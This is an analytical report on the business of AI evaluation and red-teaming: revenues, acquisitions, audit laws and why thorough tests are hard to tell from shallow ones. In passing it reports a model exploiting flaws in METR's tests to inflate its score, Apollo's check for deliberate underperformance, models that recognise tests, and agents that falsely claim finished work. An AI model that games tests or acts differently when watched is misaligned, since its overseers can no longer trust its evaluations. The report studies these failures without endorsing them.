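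Labs buy much more evaluation when it helps them improve or promote a model. Arena runs a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It began selling evaluations to labs and businesses in September 2025. Its annualised revenue was $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Roof and Drew in The Information list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. Sacra estimates that a smaller rival, Design Arena, had reached $60 million by July, mostly from a few labs.

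Arena charges by the number of comparisons, votes and prompts. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* notes that its voters work for free, whereas Mercor charges labs $60 to $200 an hour for experts. But Arena pays for the models its visitors use, so its costs are higher than those of ordinary software. Labs buy its campaigns around releases, and its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, accepts that the revenue isn't recurring in the usual sense. He says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. That money comes mainly from budgets for improving models. Users' votes measure which answers people like, so they are a poor test of whether a model schemes or helps with weapons.

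Labs' direct support for safety research is harder to total. The terms of OpenAI's contracts with testers are confidential, so outsiders rarely see the fees. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023. It gave just over $5 million to 11 projects in one round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Recipients included Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio. At its June run rate, Arena takes in more than the round's total every three weeks.

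Labs can also pay testers for each flaw they find. OpenAI runs a bounty programme for safety flaws and will consider some flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. This gives testers good reason to look for a leak that OpenAI can fix, but little reason to spend months finding out whether a training method rewards deception, because that finding may have no specific remedy.

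### Evaluation software sold slowly at first

The best early figures on business customers come from The Information's *Revenue Lags at AI Evaluation Startups*, published in spring 2025. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for building AI models, had about $50 million of annual recurring revenue in December 2024. Only 2 percent of that, about $1 million, came from Weave, its product for testing and evaluating AI applications. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, had just agreed to buy Weights & Biases for more than $1 billion, over 20 times its recurring revenue, but Weave's sales can hardly explain that price. Other evaluation start-ups also had modest revenue, and corporate customers had been slow to buy.

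Weave had been on sale for less than a year in December 2024, so its sales figures are weak evidence of demand for an established product. The figures are also nearly two years old. CoreWeave has since built evaluation and monitoring into its cloud platform, as its *2025 Annual Report* describes. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* quotes the company as saying that Weights & Biases customers signed cloud contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the second half of 2025. Evaluation tools may help CoreWeave sell computing even if they earn little themselves.

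Two start-ups that The Information named in 2025 have raised more money. Braintrust raised $80 million at an $800 million valuation in February 2026, according to Axios (2026). By then it was selling itself as an "observability" company, meaning that it helps businesses watch how a product behaves once customers are using it (SiliconANGLE's *Braintrust lands $80M funding round to become the observability layer for AI* (2026)). Patronus AI's revenue grew fifteenfold in the year to June 2026, but nearly every frontier lab had become a customer for its simulated environments, where AI agents train as well as take tests (The Next Web's *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents* (2026)). Its growth is therefore weak evidence about whether ordinary businesses now pay more for evaluation.

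Businesses can also buy red-teaming as part of a security product. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) describes Pillar Security and Straiker, which combine it with tools that find a customer's AI systems and block attacks on them. This is a sensible purchase for many companies. A shop with a refund chatbot needs to know whether it leaks information or makes false promises, and would probably waste money on twelve person-weeks of expert study. But these vendors may have little reason to make their red-teaming deeper than their rivals'.

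These customers often struggle to compare products. LayerLens' *"AI evaluation platform" now describes three different jobs* finds that five well-known vendors make almost the same promises and all show a pass rate on a dashboard. It describes a team that chooses the product with the easiest instructions, spends two weeks connecting it, and discovers in the second month that it can't use the product to answer its question. LayerLens sells a competing product, so it has an interest in making its rivals look alike, but the difficulty is familiar to software buyers.

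### Governments mostly hire their own testers

A government that wants a deep test can employ the testers itself. Its managers can then see how much work the testers do rather than inferring it from a report. The US and UK institutes have worked with OpenAI on its safeguards against biological misuse. They have also tested whole products for security flaws and reported back quickly so that OpenAI could fix them. Government testing of this kind doesn't bring commercial firms much revenue, though public bodies do buy some outside help, for example from Irregular and METR.

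### Two clean reports can look the same

A customer usually has trouble distinguishing a thorough test that found little from a shallow one, because both firms can report that they found no serious fault. Suppose that half of all new models have a serious hidden fault, and that a thorough firm finds it 80 percent of the time and a shallow firm 20 percent (all invented figures). If the thorough firm finds nothing, the chance that the model has a fault falls from 50 to 17 percent, compared with 44 percent if the shallow firm finds nothing.

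A buyer that thinks it is equally likely to have hired a thorough firm or a shallow one should put the chance of a fault at 33 percent, so it has no reason to pay the thorough firm for the full value of its work. The shallow firm spends less and can charge less. It also gives 90 percent of models a clean report, compared with 60 percent for the thorough firm, so a developer that mainly wants to release its model might prefer the shallow firm.

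Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. When buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they offer an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) sets up an experimental market of this kind for AI systems. Sellers of good and bad systems charge the same price, and some bad systems do as well as good ones on outside accuracy tests. A customer choosing a tester has much the same problem, though the experiment only covers buying AI systems.

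A shallow test can make a model look either more or less capable than it is, so a buyer can't correct for it by simply adding a safety margin. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, meaning that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person that long. People then reviewed the successful attempts and found that the model had exploited flaws in some of the tests. Without those attempts the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In one UK AI Security Institute hacking test, giving models ten times as much text to work with improved their performance by up to 59 percent, and they were still improving at the limit.

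Customers who see only a good score can also miss the most useful finding, which may be a reason for caution. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately fail questions when high marks might lead OpenAI to withhold it or remove some of its abilities. The model answered correctly, but Apollo also read its reasoning. In 52 percent of those samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, and it found none in the comparison samples.

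Buyers who can't judge the quality of the work tend to ask for things they can count, such as attacks, votes, pass rates or certificates, which software produces cheaply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditors can easily examine what is easiest to assess instead of what matters most for risk, often without meaning to. An auditor might find that a lab controls its best-known product well and never look at a more dangerous model that only the lab's staff can use. The study also found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and their work covered a single point in time.

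### Ways to show which tests are thorough

Reputation could help if customers learned which testers had missed serious faults. They usually learn this late, because serious failures are rare and labs may not disclose them. The faulty set-up that let models reach the internet during Irregular's tests came to light only through an incident, which OpenAI then described publicly. Good work is often hidden too. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published treat a tester's work as confidential and allow the tester to use it only for non-commercial research and publication, with OpenAI's approval. A firm that did excellent work on an unreleased model may therefore have trouble showing that work to its next customer. But METR, Apollo and Irregular have published reports on OpenAI's models after OpenAI's review, so testers can build a public reputation.

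Published methods would give buyers better evidence than a score. OpenAI now wants reports to state how much time and computing a test used, and how the evaluators looked for cheating and broken questions. A buyer could then see whether a firm made three attempts at a task or a hundred. Publishing the questions can spoil a test, because they may end up in a model's training data, but a firm can keep them private and still publish the time and computing it used and the checks it ran.

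Labs could also plant a known fault in a copy of a model and see whether the testers find it. This would cost little and would reward skill more directly than counting attacks does.

Liability could make developers care more about faults that a shallow test would miss, since they would have to pay for the harm. Testers could share the cost by promising compensation if they missed a fault within the scope of their work, and a firm that tests shallowly could not afford to make that promise often. The promise would be worth little for the largest harms, because the hypothetical red-teaming firm has a gross profit of $5 million a year, and Illinois counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion.

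Standards would make it easier for customers to compare firms, and the Frontier Model Forum attributes much of the current difficulty to the lack of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several levels of assurance, each requiring more access and a closer search for deception than the last, so that readers of a clean report would know how thoroughly the auditors had looked. But firms might compete to meet the minimum for each level at the lowest price.

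### Illinois requires an audit of compliance

Laws could also create customers who would not otherwise buy. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to Latham & Watkins, California and New York require such companies only to describe how they use outside assessors.

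The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it, and to assess the company's internal controls, but not to test a model. The developer must explain in the framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The auditor then has to check that the developer did the testing it promised, whether that was four months of outside testing or a week of standard tests. The audit could enforce deep evaluation at a company that had already chosen it, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

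Some of the Act's terms protect the quality of the audit. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report, which describes the method and names the staff who did the work. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor every year, so it could replace a demanding one. The Act's definitions also don't settle whether a firm that already sells tests to a lab has a financial interest in it.

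### The EU code asks for outside tests of the model

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring deep testing. CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to testing them internally (European Commission, 2025). The tests must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. Evaluators should get adequate time, staff and computing, and where appropriate, access to the model's internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter's example qualifications for evaluation teams include a relevant doctorate or three years of directly relevant work.

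Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" are open to interpretation, but the code requires the company to tell the EU's AI Office what access and resources its outside evaluators had, and to provide at least five random samples from each relevant test. This helps with the buyer's problem, because officials can examine how much work went into a test that found no problems.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe. It can also skip it if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The code doesn't set a fee for evaluators, so a company that offered poor terms might find nobody. It would then, however, have to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the model's risk.

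### The hope and the fear of a compliance market

Supporters of mandatory testing hope it will give testers steady customers. The European think tank interface argued that requiring outside assessment by default would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley suggests that the Illinois law may mark a move from disclosure to verification. With a predictable market, a firm could hire specialists permanently and wouldn't have to look for other customers between model releases.

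The fear is that companies will buy the cheapest option that satisfies the law. Airia, which sells AI governance software, tells businesses that they need systems that generate "audit-ready documentation automatically". Such software can save time on records that people would otherwise compile by hand. But an auditor could fill a report with those records and learn little about the model, and the developer would still have met its legal duty.

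Specialist testers may not win most of the Illinois work. An auditor has to show experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, so a large accounting firm could take the contract and hire a testing firm for the technical part. The market would also be small at first. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year (again, invented figures), audits would bring in $10 million. That could support a good small firm, but it is only 4 percent of the $250 million in revenue the venture fund needed from the hypothetical software seller.

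## What became of firms that built products or were bought

Few customers pay for deep testing, so a testing firm with venture investors usually needs another way to earn those investors a return. It can sell a product to a wider market or sell itself to a larger company. Alice, an Israeli firm that tests models for the labs, has raised money to keep growing on its own. SPLX, Promptfoo and Dreadnode built automated testing products, and each agreed to join a much larger company between November 2025 and November 2026.

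### Alice and its archive

Alice was called ActiveFence for most of its history, and tracked terrorist propaganda, child abuse and other harmful material for online platforms. People and Computers (2026), an Israeli technology publication, dates its founding to 2018. Dina (2026), in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*, reports that the company spent eight years cataloguing the most harmful material online and now uses the archive to test AI.

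Before a lab releases a model, Alice's researchers attack it with malicious requests and agent tasks. They look for prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and behaviour the lab did not intend. After release, Alice's customers are businesses that use the model. These businesses set their own policies on top of the lab's safeguards and run simulated attacks to find data leaks and compliance breaches.

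Alice pays once to collect an example of abuse and can then try it on every customer's model, so its archive spreads the cost of expert work much as Promptfoo's library of attacks does. The archive should help most in testing for harms that people already commit online, and probably much less for risks like scheming, because records of human abuse contain no examples of it.

In August 2026 Alice raised $140 million in a round led by Apax Digital Funds, which took a board seat, bringing Alice's total funding to $280 million. Alice did not announce a valuation. Dina reports that chief executive Noam Schwartz told Bloomberg it was close to $1 billion, while Calcalist put it at $700 million to $800 million and Globes at $800 million. Alice (2026) says its annual recurring revenue is approaching $100 million, so the round valued the company at roughly 7 to 10 times revenue. The median listed software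 company was worth 4.3 times revenue that month.

That is a good price for a firm that still employs many testers. According to company figures in HedgeCo.Net's *Alice Raised $140 Million Led by Apax Digital* (2026), Alice has more than 150 specialists in its research lab and works for eight of the top ten AI labs. If 150 specialists cost $7,500 a week each, as in the invented red-teaming firm, they would cost $58.5 million a year. If all of that were a direct cost, Alice's gross margin would be about 41 percent before computing costs. If they cost half as much, the margin would be about 71 percent, and it could be higher still if Alice counts their pay as research spending. Alice has not published its margin or said how much of its revenue comes from subscriptions.

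Custom testing therefore seems to have survived at Alice, at least judging by headcount. Outsiders can't judge how deep the testing is, because Schwartz declined to say which models the company had tested, citing confidentiality. Walla (2026), an Israeli news site, reports that Alice plans to expand its development centre in Israel and fill dozens of jobs. If most of the new staff are software engineers, testers will make up a smaller share of the company, even if their number doesn't fall.

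### Promptfoo inside OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo on March 9, 2026, for an undisclosed price. By April, Promptfoo's project page described it as part of OpenAI. Promptfoo had raised $23.4 million, including $18.4 million in July 2025. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites PitchBook data for a valuation of $86 million after that round, close to Sacra's figure. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) also cites PitchBook, but for $119 million after a $22 million round. The lower valuation is more credible because it matches the round size Promptfoo announced, but OpenAI could have paid much more or less than either.

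Promptfoo began as free software and did not have to give up a consulting business. It had only 23 employees when it agreed to its sale to OpenAI, according to Webster and D'Angelo in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. More than 350,000 developers had used the tool, and 130,000 used it each month.

OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's automated tests into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents at work. Frontier customers would get test attacks on their agents, checks during development, and records for auditors and regulators. The announcement doesn't mention bespoke evaluations. OpenAI now offers enterprises a managed red-teaming service, which is the clearest public sign that customers can still pay for help beyond the software.

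The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that OpenAI pledged to keep Promptfoo open source under its existing licence and to continue supporting current customers. Webster and D'Angelo also promised that the tool would still work with many providers' models. OpenAI has kept its open-source promise so far. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) found that Promptfoo had released a new version on October 25 and that its developers were still changing the code on November 9. The free version's monthly limit had not changed.

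Sacra expects some businesses that use several companies' models to look for a tester with no ties to any of those companies, even if Promptfoo can still test all the models. The worry is reasonable, since Promptfoo's page lists Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, among the tool's users. The free licence gives users some protection because it lets anyone copy the code and maintain a separate version. The basic evaluations run on the user's own machine, but some of the attack modules work only through Promptfoo's servers. A bank that wanted to use those modules on an assistant built with Claude would have to send a description of the assistant to a company that OpenAI owns.

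### Dreadnode, SPLX and perhaps one owner for both

Dreadnode's founders were Will Pearce, who had led NVIDIA's AI red team, and Nick Landers, a former head of research at the penetration-testing company NetSPI. Dreadnode's first platform was Crucible, the practice site that supplied the data for Mulla and colleagues' comparison of manual and automated attacks. According to its investor Decibel, thousands of people took part and Dreadnode collected about 10 million data points on attacking and misusing AI.

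Dreadnode raised $14 million to develop and sell two products, according to SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems*. Strikes was an environment for training AI agents to hack, and Spyglass tested AI systems already in use by attacking them. Dreadnode's current platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents and ranks the flaws it finds by severity.

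CrowdStrike, a large security company, announced on November 3, 2026 that it had agreed to buy Dreadnode (dpa-AFX, *CrowdStrike To Buy Dreadnode, Fiddler AI To Boost AI Trust*, 2026). The price was $95 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Otto's *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (2026). CrowdStrike will pay mostly in cash, with the rest in stock over time. Agent Security Index listed the purchase as incomplete on November 9, and CrowdStrike expected to complete it by the end of January 2027.

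Dreadnode's technology will go into Falcon Guardian, a product that finds the AI agents in a company's systems and checks them against security standards. Deutscher (2026) says in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* that Guardian will use the flaws Dreadnode finds to recommend improvements. CrowdStrike's published plans are about the software, but Dreadnode's specialists could also strengthen the expert-led AI red-team service that CrowdStrike launched in November 2024 (CrowdStrike, 2024).

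The same announcement included the purchase of Fiddler, which traces what agents do and why, for a reported $400 million, more than four times the price of Dreadnode. Neither company's revenue is public, so the gap may only reflect a difference in size. It would also fit Sacra's view that constantly monitoring live systems is a more valuable business than testing them before release.

SPLX, founded in 2023, sold automated red-teaming for chatbots and agents. The cloud security company Zscaler bought it on November 3, 2025 for an undisclosed price. According to Techzine's *Zscaler protects the entire AI lifecycle after acquiring SPLX*, SPLX by then offered more than 5,000 attack simulations with advice on fixes, as well as software that finds a customer's AI systems and blocks attacks on them. Help Net Security's *Zscaler acquires SPLX to help organizations secure their AI investments* quotes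 Zscaler as aiming to be "the trusted partner" for businesses that adopt AI. Zscaler's stated plans concern SPLX's tools and don't mention custom testing.

On November 23, 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler too. If both purchases go through, CrowdStrike will own two competing red-teaming products and can sell to about 8,000 Zscaler customers. It probably would not maintain two attack libraries for long.

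| Firm | First work | Main product now | Money | Status | Public sign of custom testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Tracking harmful material online | Model testing, safeguards, simulated attacks | $280 million raised | Independent | More than 150 specialists, work for labs |
| Promptfoo | Free testing tool | Automated testing, now going into OpenAI Frontier | $23.4 million raised, sale price undisclosed | Agreed March 9, 2026; part of OpenAI by April | OpenAI's managed red-teaming service |
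| Dreadnode | Practice site for attacking AI | Automated attacks on models and agents | $14 million round, $95 million reported price | Agreement announced November 3, 2026; not complete on November 9 | Buyer's own expert service |
| SPLX | Automated testing of AI applications | Simulated attacks, discovery, safeguards | Sale price undisclosed | Zscaler bought it on November 3, 2025 | None announced |
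| Gray Swan | AI security research and testing | Continuous testing and live protection | Not disclosed | Independent | Public attack competitions |

### Gray Swan keeps its human attackers

Gray Swan sells two products, Shade for continuous testing and Cygnal for protecting systems in use. It also still runs public competitions, which give it low-cost access to skilled human testers. A single contest gave it thousands of successful attacks without any new hires.

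Labs can learn from such attacks, and the company can use them to improve its own software, but contests with set scenarios can't replace a specialist who spends weeks studying one system.

Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena, began as an academic project and brought in more money by selling evaluations. This moved few experts away from safety work, because Arena had always measured users' preferences.

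### What a larger owner can afford

An acquisition can make a testing firm's low margin irrelevant. Suppose a security company with $5 billion of revenue and a 78 percent gross margin buys the invented red-teaming firm, which has $10 million of revenue and a 50 percent margin. The combined margin is 77.9 percent. If the new owner lets the testers spend twice as long on every job at the same price, the testing business has no gross profit left, but the combined margin only falls to 77.8 percent, a change no investor would notice.

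The owner may even gain from this. If good testing persuaded customers who bring in 1 percent of the owner's revenue to stay, it would save $50 million a year, five times what the testing firm earned by itself. Testers inside a large company could therefore, in principle, do deeper work than they could afford to do at a venture-backed start-up.

A company that buys a testing firm will want the kind of testing that helps it keep its customers. CrowdStrike and Zscaler sell subscriptions to thousands of businesses, which mostly need frequent checks of ordinary agents. A manager at either company would have trouble justifying four months of the best testers' time on one lab's training records, unless the lab paid very well or the work led to a product.

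A testing firm can also lose potential customers when a lab buys it. OpenAI and Google were wary of Scale AI after Meta invested in it, and rival labs would be just as wary of showing their unreleased models to a tester that OpenAI owns. Promptfoo's main customers were businesses that build on existing models, so it had less work on unreleased models to lose than Irregular or Apollo Research would if a lab bought them.

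Promptfoo also cannot independently check OpenAI itself. OpenAI still brings in outsiders for that, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes terms on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. If a lab bought Apollo or METR, it would damage independent testing far more than the purchase of Promptfoo has.

A security company makes a more neutral owner than a lab, but it has interests of its own. CrowdStrike expects its two purchases to improve SafeMind, its AI models for security work, according to Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*. A customer might want to know whether the flaws found in its agents will become training material. A minority investor can raise similar questions. The security company SentinelOne took part in Alice's funding round, and Dina points out that the two companies sell to the same buyers.

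### How penetration testing divided

Ordinary security testing went through a similar change over the past three decades. In the 1990s, programmers began to automate checking machines for already documented weaknesses, the repetitive part of penetration testing. Nessus, a free scanner released in 1998, became one of the best-known of these tools.

Three kinds of business grew out of this. Companies such as Tenable, which took over Nessus, sell scanning products. Qualys sells scanning as an internet subscription, and newer platforms such as Cobalt sell subscriptions for booking human testers. Consultancies such as NCC Group and Trail of Bits still sell specialists' time. NCC Group's cyber margin of under 40 percent suggests that a consultancy can survive alongside scanners without ever reaching software margins.

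Nessus is also a warning about promises to keep a tool open. Tenable closed the source code of new versions in 2005, and other developers continued the last free version as OpenVAS. Promptfoo's users could do the same if OpenAI changed its policy, but they would have to write new attacks themselves.

The evidence on thoroughness favours using both people and scanners. In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (2010), Doupé, Cova and Vigna ran eleven web scanners against a website they had built with known flaws. The scanners missed whole classes of flaw, partly because they had trouble reaching pages that take a user several steps to get to. *One Technique Is Not Enough* (2011), by Austin and Williams, compared testing methods on two electronic health record systems. Automated penetration testing found the most flaws per hour, but systematic manual testing found the most design flaws, and the methods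 rarely found the same flaws. Both studies are old, and current tools are much better, particularly those that use AI agents.

Rules helped preserve demand for human testers. The payment card industry's security standard has long required both quarterly scans and a yearly penetration test, so a shop that handles card data can't simply buy a scanner. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, complains that most organisations use "point-in-time assessments", such as the yearly test, to answer a question that needs continuous proof, according to BriefGlance's *Cyber Titans Kurtz and Mandia Reunite to Battle AI Threats at Armadin*. He said this when he joined the board of Armadin, which sells an alternative. CrowdStrike introduced its own alternative, autonomous red-teaming for ordinary security, in September 2026, according to Villamil (2026) in *Autonomous red teaming debuts at CrowdStrike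 Fal.Con*.

Scanning products will probably cover less of the work in AI safety than they did in network security, at least for the questions that interest Apollo. A scanner works well when it can recognise a program with a documented flaw, and security researchers have catalogued such flaws publicly for decades. Evaluators have no similar catalogue of hidden aims in AI models. Unlike a web server, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

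### Investors were only one cause

None of the four firms that took investment or sold themselves is a clear case of investors turning a consultancy into a software company. Promptfoo's free tool existed before its first funding round, SPLX sold automated testing from early on, and Dreadnode already had its two products when it raised $14 million. Alice is the closest to a real conversion, but its customers can explain much of the change. Quasa's *Alice Raises $140M as Reported ARR Nears $100M* (2026) cites company figures showing that the AI part of the business had grown more than 500 percent over two years by the time Apax invested. Earlier investors had already put in $140 million, so they may have encouraged the change.

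Investors' preference for software may work mainly through which firms they fund, rather than through pressure on firms to build products. If they back teams that already have a product, specialists who sell only their time have to grow from fees, find donors or stay small. This would affect how much deep testing the field can offer without changing any company's plans, and news about funding rounds would not reveal it.

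Free tools gave these firms another reason to seek a larger partner. Agent Security Index lists ten open-source tools for red-teaming or evaluation, including NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and one from Tencent. Sacra thinks garak forces Promptfoo to compete on reports, collaboration and regular updates, because customers expect basic scanning to be free. Paid products can also be cheap. Enkrypt AI's highest published price is $1,499 a month, or about $18,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of the price of the hypothetical $200,000 engagement.

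Large suppliers add to the pressure by including red-teaming in a wider package. Cisco built its AI security product around Robust Intelligence, and Check Point bought Lakera. Sacra notes that a Cisco customer can add the testing without assessing a new supplier. A small firm can therefore lose the sale even if its test is better. A founder who owned the whole company would face this problem too, and might well choose to sell.

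Better AI has changed what customers need. Otto explains that an agent can have valid credentials and approved tools and still ignore instructions or claim to have finished work it never did. Older security tests don't check for these failures. Businesses began deploying AI agents in large numbers just as security companies were filling out their product ranges, which helps explain why so many acquisitions came within a year.

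Venture funds need sales like these, but the sums were small by their standards. A fund with 10 percent of Dreadnode would get $9.5 million from a $95 million sale, less than a twentieth of the $200 million the hypothetical fund needed from one holding. Ten percent of Alice would be worth $70 million to $100 million. Investors may have been glad to take a modest return, or the founders may have wanted to sell when investors would have preferred to wait. The public statements mostly express thanks and don't show which.

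### The firms that don't make the news

Companies that close usually don't get the press coverage that goes to those that raise $140 million or find a famous buyer. Of the six commercial platforms in Agent Security Index's comparison, three were sold or agreed to a sale within about a year: SPLX, Dreadnode and Enkrypt AI. The software company Anaconda announced in August 2026 that it was buying Enkrypt AI. That share is high, but the comparison covers only platforms still on the market in November, so it omits any that had already failed. It also omits consultancies without a product.

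The list of free tools includes some less successful projects. The code for promptmap had not changed since December 2025, and the code for FuzzyAI had not changed since February. Some undisclosed acquisition prices may also have been disappointing, because a seller has more reason to publicise a high price than a low one. To find out how often testing firms keep doing deep work, someone would need to list all those founded in a given year, including small consultancies, and check several years later what their staff were doing.
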